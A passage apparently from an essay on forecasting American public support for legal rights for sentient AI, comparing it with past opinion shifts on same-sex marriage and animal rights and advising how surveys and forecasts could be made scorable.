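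Accepting AI rights may also burden others more than accepting same-sex marriage did. Caviola and Saad cite writers who worry that moral consideration for AI systems would come at humans' expense, and others who fear it would let the people responsible for harmful algorithms escape blame. These are arguments about harm and fairness. Such arguments mostly favoured acceptance of same-sex marriage, but both sides have them on AI rights, so the argument advantage would probably be smaller, and moral argument theory predicts direction poorly when the advantage is small.

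Fear of AI could push opinion the other way. As perceived threat increased between 2021 and 2023, support for policies to protect sentient AIs fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that attention to the dangers of AI may reduce moral consideration for it. The evidence is mixed. In 2021, people who were more cautious about sentient AI were no less inclined to give it moral consideration, but they did expect its welfare to matter less as a social issue in the future.

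Some features of digital minds have no good precedent in the records on animals or gay people. A company can make, copy and own them. Caviola and Saad found that the median expert expected digital minds to have a combined capacity for welfare equal to that of a billion humans within five years of the first one. If that happened and each digital mind had a vote, humans could lose every election, a risk that no earlier extension of rights carried. A person in 2033 might therefore support strong protection from cruelty but oppose all political rights, and the earlier records are not much help in predicting how that person would answer a question about "legal rights".

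Nobody seriously disputed that gay people had minds, but the dispute over whether AI systems have them may never end. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) accept that scientists will develop better tests of what AI systems can do, but argue that tests alone can't establish whether any system is conscious. They see the debate over AI consciousness as a proxy battle over whether AI should have moral and legal protection. If they are right, people will tend to judge AI conscious or not according to whether they want to grant it rights, so forecasters can't assume that belief in sentience comes first and then changes opinion about rights.

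A strong objection to relying on the AIMS wording alone is that support for rights for sentient AI could reach 80 percent with no practical effect if most people always deny that any AI is sentient. According to Down To Earth, a survey of 1,202 Americans found that 45 percent thought future AI could never become conscious, 23 percent thought it could, and the rest were unsure.

None of these comparisons is good enough to use alone. In a less encouraging case, the moral acceptability of changing one's gender fell by 8 points in five years. A fall twice as large would leave support for AI rights at 22 percent.

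| Comparison | Change per decade (points) | Support for AI rights in 2033 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, 1996–2022 | +17 | 55 |
| Equal rights for animals, 2008–2015 | +10 | 48 |
| Typical attitude | 0 | 38 |
| Changing one's gender, 2021–2026 | −16 | 22 |

A forecaster could give the typical attitude half the weight and split the rest equally among the other three. The weighted average is then 40 percent, barely different from no change. The choice of comparison affects the range much more than it affects the central forecast.

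### Making forecasts that can be scored

Surveyors can help most by keeping the wording fixed, including the answer options and instructions. AIMS made only one small change between 2021 and 2023, and even that could have affected a result. The 2021 survey asked how many years it would take for AIs to be sentient, and told people to enter 0 for "never" and −1 if sentient AIs already existed. The 2023 survey swapped these codes. The analysis left out people who answered "never" and counted "already" as zero years, so anyone who typed 0 without reading the instructions was excluded from the 2021 median but lowered the 2023 one. The median fell from 10 years to 5, though the change wasn't statistically significant.

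Surveyors should also keep the source of their respondents fixed, since AIMS results on a ban differed by 9 points between two samples taken in the same months. AI systems will change even if the wording of the questions doesn't, so it would help to ask people which AI they were thinking of. If support for rights rises only as more people name chatbots, the increase may come from a change in which AI people have in mind, which the overall figure would not show.

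Panel surveys that interview each person at least three times are more valuable for AI than for most subjects, because so many first answers are probably guesses. They can also show whether people who start using chatbots change their views afterwards or already had different views.

Forecasters should publish a date, a survey question and a range. They should also say how they will treat people with no opinion, since that choice changed the 2021 result on legal rights by 5 points. We won't learn much from short-term forecasts alone if opinion moves at its usual pace, but a forecaster can publish figures for one, five and ten years ahead at the same time, with the no-change forecast beside each.

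Average opinion and the spread of opinion need separate forecasts. The Down To Earth article argues that AI consciousness could become as divisive as abortion. That could happen without any change in the average, since American opinion on abortion has stayed within a fairly narrow band for decades. Spread can be measured by the gap between the parties, which is now about zero on AI rights, or by the share of people who strongly agree or strongly disagree. If 38 percent "somewhat agree" today and 38 percent "strongly agree" in 2033, the AIMS figure will be the same even though the politics will be very different.

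A forecast should also include an explicit probability that opinion will move against the expected direction. Many of the methods applied to same-sex marriage could not predict a fall in support, so they assigned the later decline zero probability. For a new issue like AI rights, where even the direction of change is unclear, the probability of a reversal should be large.

In an illustrative forecast for the AIMS question on legal rights, a forecaster might give a median of 40 percent support in spring 2033 among people with an opinion, and an 80 percent chance that the result will be between 25 and 55 percent. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, this implies a 6 percent chance that support will rise by at least 20 points from its 2023 level and about a 27 percent chance that it will fall by at least 5. The forecaster might add a 30 percent chance that Democrats and Republicans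 will differ by more than 15 points. That last figure is a guess, but publishing a series of such guesses before the results are known would eventually show how good the forecaster is.
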